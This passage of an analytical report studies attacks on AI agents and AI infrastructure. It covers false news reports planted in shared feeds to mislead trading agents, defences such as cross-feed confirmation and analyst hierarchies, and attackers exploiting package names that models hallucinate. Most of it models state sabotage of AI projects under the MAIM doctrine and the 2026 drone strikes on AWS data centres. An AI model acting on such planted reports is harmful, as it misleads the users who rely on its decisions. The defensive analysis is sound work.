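Agents could instead wait for independent feeds to confirm a report before acting on it. If every agent needed two feeds to agree, an attack would cost 40 and succeed a quarter of the time, for a return of 10. With three feeds, the attacker would lose 35. Confirmation deters the attack with fewer feeds than splitting the agents does, but it makes agents miss real news. If each feed independently carries a true story in time with probability 0.8, an agent that needs all three will act on only 51% of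 true stories.

Wang and Saxena recommend this kind of check but have not tested it, and they stress that the sources must be independent. If three feeds all pick up the same false post, the attacker has to plant it only once and the return is 80 again.

One test divided the trading decision among several models that read the same feed. When three analysts reported to a model that combined their views before the trader acted, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. At that rate, attacking a feed shared by 200 agents would lose the attacker 2. When the analysts debated as equals, the rate was still 74%, so adding models does little unless one of them weighs the others' reports. The test used only eight stocks and fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew how the models were organised might do better.

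Using models from different developers gives only limited protection. Wang and Saxena tried the 12 false reports that had worked best on their main agent against four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The reports changed between 46% and 72% of decisions, depending on the model. If half of the 200 agents used the most resistant model and half used the least resistant, a false report would mislead about 118 of them, compared with 92 if all used the most resistant. Using only that model would therefore protect more agents than using a mixture, although a new attack designed for it could affect them all. The researchers did not test the strongest models of 2026.

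Different models can also make the same mistakes. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* (2026) reports that leading models invent the same names for nonexistent software packages. Attackers register those names and wait for developers to install the packages. Two companies could use coding assistants from different vendors and still install the same malicious package.

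Diversity in one part of a system may not help if another part is shared. A company could spread its work over many models and still keep the keys for all of them in one gateway. LiteLLM, for example, supports about 140 AI providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. Similarly, if the four news feeds all used one publishing tool that cost 20 to attack, the attacker's return would go back up to 80. Before paying for a second supplier, a company should find out what both suppliers depend on.

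## Attacks by states on AI projects and data centres

The attackers in the earlier cases mostly wanted to use an AI system or make money from it. A state may instead want to stop a rival's system from working, or stop its developer from finishing it. Such an attacker gains from the harm it does, so it may destroy a project even if its own model is just as good and it has no reason to steal the weights.

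### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable any rival project that seeks dominance by building superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built such a system would endanger its rivals if it lost control of the system, and also if it kept control, because the system could help it develop weapons that nobody else can match. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

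They describe a ladder of increasingly open attacks:

1. Spies collect information about the project from its developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Military forces strike the data centres or their power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

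Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step will probably be unnecessary. The second step is hard to detect because training often goes wrong for innocent reasons.

In this theory, the most attractive target is the project most likely to give its owner a decisive lead, even if another project has more customers. Attackers should spare data centres that only run consumer services, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help distinguish these from data centres running threatening projects. One alarmed rival is enough to cause an attack, which should come before the project nears completion.

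A made-up example shows how a rival might choose when to attack. Suppose a project is equally likely to finish at any time between month 12 and month 32, and an attack destroys all its progress so far. An attack in month 16 has an 80% chance of coming in time and, if it does, sets the project back 16 months. The average delay is therefore 12.8 months, the longest for any month. But if arriving too late is as bad for the rival as losing 30 months of delay, it should attack in month 12, while it is still sure to be in time. A rival with the same priorities but worse intelligence, who thinks the project is equally likely to finish at any time between month 6 and month 38, should attack in month 6. The expected finishing date is the same, but greater uncertainty brings the attack forward by six months.

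### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, the countries choose only once. Their economies grow most if both cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

Any payoffs in the right order produce this result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the values 4, 3, 2 and 0 for a choice between racing to build advanced AI and holding back. Applied to sabotage instead, with the American payoff first, the same values give this table:

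| | China holds back | China sabotages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US sabotages | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. China faces the same choice, so both countries sabotage and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

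Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later.

The payoffs in the table suggest one possible reason. Suppose both countries refrain from sabotage until one of them breaks the truce, and then sabotage each other forever. Neither gains by striking first if each values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If a wonder weapon raises the payoff from one-sided sabotage from 4 to 10, each must value next year's payoff at least 87.5% as much as this year's. If the weapon ended the rivalry for good, there would be no later rounds in which to retaliate.

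Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These could give the countries a reason to cooperate on keeping AI from those who would misuse it. In the example, suppose each act of sabotage also lowers both countries' payoffs by *r*, perhaps because their developers hurry to catch up and neglect safety. If *r* is below 1, neither country's choice changes. If *r* is between 1 and 2, mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are both stable, so each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If *r* is above 2, each country does better by not sabotaging, whatever the other does.

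Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about racing. They think it is in nobody's interest once a country counts the catastrophic risks, including the risk that a rival starts a war to stop that country from winning. In both games, the result depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

### Why the leader draws the most attacks

A game between two countries can't show which of several rivals a saboteur would choose. Economists have studied that question in contests such as competitions for promotion. Kong-Pin Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003) finds that more able contestants attract more attacks, so the most able contestant doesn't necessarily have the best chance of winning.

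Chen's contestants are employees, but the same thing can happen with AI projects. Suppose three projects have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and each project's chance of winning the race is its share of the total strength. Each project sabotages one rival, which halves that rival's strength.

| Project | Strength | Whom it attacks | Chance of winning without sabotage | Chance after all three attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
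| A | 5 | B | 50% | 26% |
| B | 3 | A | 30% | 32% |
| C | 2 | A | 20% | 42% |

A suffers two attacks, B one and C none, which leaves the weakest project as the favourite.

The leader is the best target here because halving a strong project destroys more than halving a weak one. If each attack instead removed one unit of strength from any project, C would do equally well by attacking A or B. Corrupting a training run is probably closer to halving, because a larger project loses more work. A missile that destroys one building may be closer to removing a fixed amount.

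Rivals may also wait for each other to act. If only C attacked A, C's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 27%, but B's would rise from 30% to 40% without B doing anything. C may therefore wait for B to attack. So one alarmed rival is less certain to stop a project than Hendrycks and colleagues expect, unless it is alarmed enough to act alone.

### What could stop the threat from working

Nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable event, the launch of a missile. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI advances in small steps, and it is unclear which step should trigger an attack. In replies below their essay, defenders of MAIM suggest drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. They expect this stage to last months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

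In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objects that automated research might move too fast, and that waiting for it would leave little margin for error. The team would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor this earlier line more easily, but it would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also change the targets, because a chip factory or a large data centre could provoke an attack before anyone knew what its owners would use it for.

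A state also has to find a project before it can attack it. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might hide one underground or spread it over many sites. The defenders of MAIM answer that large projects currently need huge concentrations of computers, which other states can watch and cripple. They want states to keep the computers concentrated, by agreement if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a state can threaten sabotage to persuade a rival to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

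Fear of retaliation may deter a state from attacking even when it knows what to target. According to Wildeford and Delaney, American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If China values stopping an American project at 100 and a war at −1,000, and an attack has a 50% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of starting a war is below 5%. The escalation ladder partly addresses this problem because it begins with sabotage that the victim may not notice or be able to trace. Covert sabotage is therefore a more credible threat than a missile strike, though it may do less damage.

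In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. The attacker might not need to hit that many if a project depends on a few enormous sites, as the defenders of MAIM assume. Mazarr also worries about what a credible threat would do. An earlier critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may misread what it sees. The example in which uncertainty brings the attack forward supports this worry.

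Developers can also recover, because they monitor training closely and can return to the last good version of a model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, which the author acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either.

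The defenders' best reply is that a state has most to fear from a large gap between itself and its rival. If the United States is six months ahead, as Wildeford and Delaney estimate for recent years, a four-month delay to its work would cut that lead to two months. But if the United States retaliated and delayed China by four months, the six-month lead would return, and both countries would have lost four months relative to any third country.

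A delay may also be too small a threat to deter anyone. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 20, and successful sabotage would make it worthless. The state will go ahead unless sabotage has more than an 80% chance of success. If finishing is worth 1,000, sabotage needs more than a 98% chance of success to deter the state. MIRI argues, without using numbers, that the higher the stakes, the harder it is to deter a state by threatening only the project itself. Threatening other things the state values is the alternative, but it is much more dangerous.

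The stakes depend largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, in which case no project would ever be worth starting a war over. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the opposite view, in which a small lead grows rapidly once AI can automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction of open attacks depends on something close to this view. Covert sabotage of the leading project is plausible on either view, since it has smaller downsides than an open attack and even a modest delay has some value.

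### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Most of these objections concern an attack that might start a war. An attacker already at war has less to fear from escalation. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, was also damaged. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

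AWS at first reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at a site in the UAE. It confirmed the next day that they were drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. The drones damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from firefighting did further damage.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. They told state media that they wanted to identify the role of the data centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The claim that Iran chose the Bahrain site deliberately came from the Iranian news agency Fars, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Other accounts differ:

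| | Two data centres in the UAE | Data centre in Bahrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Drones struck both directly | A drone struck close by |
| Iranian side | The Guards claimed the attacks | Fars called the attack deliberate |
| RUSI | "Highly likely" deliberate | Debris from a nearby strike |

RUSI bases its judgement about the UAE on the precision of Iran's other strikes and on the size of data centres, which makes them easy for these drones to hit. In Bahrain's case, Fars had a reason to present a near miss as a success. There is therefore good evidence that Iran meant to hit data centres in the UAE, but much weaker evidence that it meant to hit one in Bahrain in March.

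Iran's stated reason is also doubtful, because hitting a data centre reveals little about who uses it unless a military system visibly fails. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but nobody has said publicly whether the strikes affected any of it. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites were used for military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies, use up its enemies' air defences and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

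Suppose a site is worth 100 to Iran as a target if it does military work, and 15 if it doesn't, because an attack would still cause disruption. If Iran thinks there is a 10% chance that the site does military work, the site is worth 23.5 on average, and most of that comes from the disruption. Moving the military work elsewhere and persuading Iran of it would reduce the value only to 15.

Later in March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of possible targets. All Israel News counted 29 offices, data centres and research centres in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE, belonging to seven American companies. Desmarais (2026) writes in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* that most of the sites were listed because they develop AI or coordinate cloud services. Tasnim singled out four offices of Oracle, IBM and Google for alleged links to military organisations. Some of the sites were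 only advertising sales offices.

Capacity's *Iran's IRGC lists US tech firms as 'potential targets'* (2026) reports that on 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies, accused them of helping to plan and monitor American strikes, and threatened to attack them the next day. The Guards also said they had attacked an AWS building in Bahrain, days after a warning to American companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack.

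A published list of targets is a poor predictor of which site will be attacked next, because threats are easy to make and can force the defender to spread its protection. If a defender has enough air defence for six sites and all 29 seem equally likely targets, each gets a coverage of only 0.21, including the one the attacker wanted to hit all along.

The choice of target also depends on the attacker's aim. *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes, who expects an attacker who wants to show how vulnerable the systems are to choose the big cloud companies. An attacker who wants to disrupt American military data processing might prefer data centres owned by OpenAI or Anthropic. Shires adds that oil refineries and desalination plants are often more interesting targets than either. Moving air defences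 from a refinery to a data centre could therefore make the refinery the next target.

Iran's strikes don't fit MAIM well. Iran didn't mention a bid for superintelligence in its stated reasons, and the strikes mostly disrupted everyday services of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues want attackers to spare. But Wildeford and Delaney had argued in the same debate that missile attacks on data centres were widely seen as unacceptable. That restraint seems to be weaker than they supposed, at least for a country already under attack.

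### When the defender can move the work

After the strikes, AWS advised its customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media. Most of the games in the earlier sections have no such step, because they end with the attack. Defender-attacker-defender models add it. Gerald Brown and three colleagues described models of this kind in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006), which is about systems such as electricity networks and not about AI. The game has three stages:

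1. The defender decides what to harden, duplicate or build.
2. The attacker sees the result and chooses what to destroy.
3. The defender uses whatever is left as well as it can.

The solution works backwards. For each possible attack, the defender finds the best way to reroute its work. The attacker then chooses the attack that still causes the largest loss. Knowing this, the defender chooses the protection that makes that loss as small as possible.

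Suppose Site A carries 60 units of work that can run elsewhere if there is room. Site B carries 40 units that must stay there, perhaps because the law requires the data to remain in the country. The attacker can destroy one site.

| Spare capacity elsewhere | Loss from attacking A | Loss from attacking B | Better target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | B |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | B |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | A |

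Site B is the better target if more than 20 units of spare capacity are available for A's work, even though A is 50% larger. In that case, ranking data centres by size would identify the wrong target.

An attacker who can hit two sites may choose differently. If all 60 units of spare capacity are at Site C, the defender loses 40 units of work when A and B are destroyed, because A's work moves to C. Destroying A and C raises the loss to 60. The most damaging pair therefore includes Site C, even though it does no work before the attack and would be pointless to attack alone.

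AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one disaster should not affect them all. In March, Shires thought that if a drone took a data centre offline, its work could move to others in the same region without much trouble. Fortune (2026) reported after two days that the recovery in the UAE was progressing, but Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS was already warning of a prolonged recovery. In April, the AWS region in Bahrain lost a second zone and went completely offline.

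On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data and resources held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

Most customers in Bahrain escaped the worst because they moved out during the long gap between the two disruptions. AWS had advised them to leave after it lost the first zone, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. In the three-site example, if A's work can move out of the region at 15 units a week, a second attack after one week hits 45 units and one after four weeks hits none. An attacker seeking to do the most damage would therefore hit both sites at once or close together. AWS's customers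 can't count on such a long gap next time.

The remaining loss is also hard to estimate in advance. RUSI says most governments don't know in detail which important services depend on which data centres. Cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs, and that location can change. An attacker may therefore struggle to tell Site A from Site B, which would give it some reason to attack the largest building after all.

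### Hardening, spare capacity and dispersal

The best way to protect Site B depends on how many attacks it has to survive. Suppose each attack on a site succeeds with probability 0.8, or 0.4 if the site is hardened. The defender could also divide the 40 units among four sites, or get permission to keep a full copy and enough spare computers at one other site. The table gives the expected loss if the attacker uses its attacks in the most damaging way.

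| Protection | One attack | Four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 39.9 |
| Hardening | 16 | 34.8 |
| Dispersal over four sites | 8 | 32 |
| Spare site within the attacker's range | 0 | 36.9 |
| Spare site out of range | 0 | 0 |

A spare site within the attacker's range prevents the loss from a single attack, but it does worse than hardening or dispersal against four attacks, because the attacker can aim two at each site. A spare site out of range prevents the loss in both cases. This is the reasoning behind sending customers to Europe, and it suggests laws requiring data to stay in a small country at war can do a lot of harm. Ukraine expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, which RUSI cites as evidence for spreading data across borders.

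Another advantage of spare capacity is that the same reserve can protect several sites. If B's work could move too, the 60 spare units would be enough for an attack on either A or B, whereas hardening A would not protect B. An attack on both would leave 40 units of work with nowhere to run. A cloud company whose customers all plan to use the same region in an emergency should check that the region could hold them all.

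Hardening has to protect cooling and power equipment as well as computers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, notes that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Generators and gas turbines are similarly exposed. A very large AI data centre could be built entirely underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. According to The Times of Israel, the UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant buildings, as well as dispersal, for a major AI project.

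A frontier training run is harder to move to another data centre than a banking app. The developer can keep copies of the weights in many places at little cost, but it can't easily replace a huge cluster of chips. A large training site is therefore more like Site B, and attractive to a rival that wants to delay the project.

The developer may, however, have a reserve in the chips that serve its customers. Suppose it trains a model on 70 units of computing power and runs its chatbot on another 80. If an attack destroys the training site, the developer can shut down most of the chatbot and continue training from the last saved copy, provided the chatbot's chips are suitable. A rival determined to stop the training would have to attack the chatbot's data centres as well, which weakens the idea that attackers will spare consumer services. Inspections would not solve this problem, because even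 if inspectors truthfully reported that no training was taking place at those data centres, the developer could move it there after an attack.

Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating AI infrastructure so that such attacks would be futile, and having both countries promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead have states agree not to fortify the largest projects, because even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was under way. They do favour remote sites, so that an attack would not endanger a city.

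The risk of provoking an attack depends largely on how long the protection takes to build. If an underground site needs six years and a rival believes it will be unable to stop the project afterwards, the rival's best time to attack is during construction. Copying data to another continent carries little of this risk, because it takes weeks and does not hide or shield a training project. A government worried about both kinds of attack could start by copying its data.
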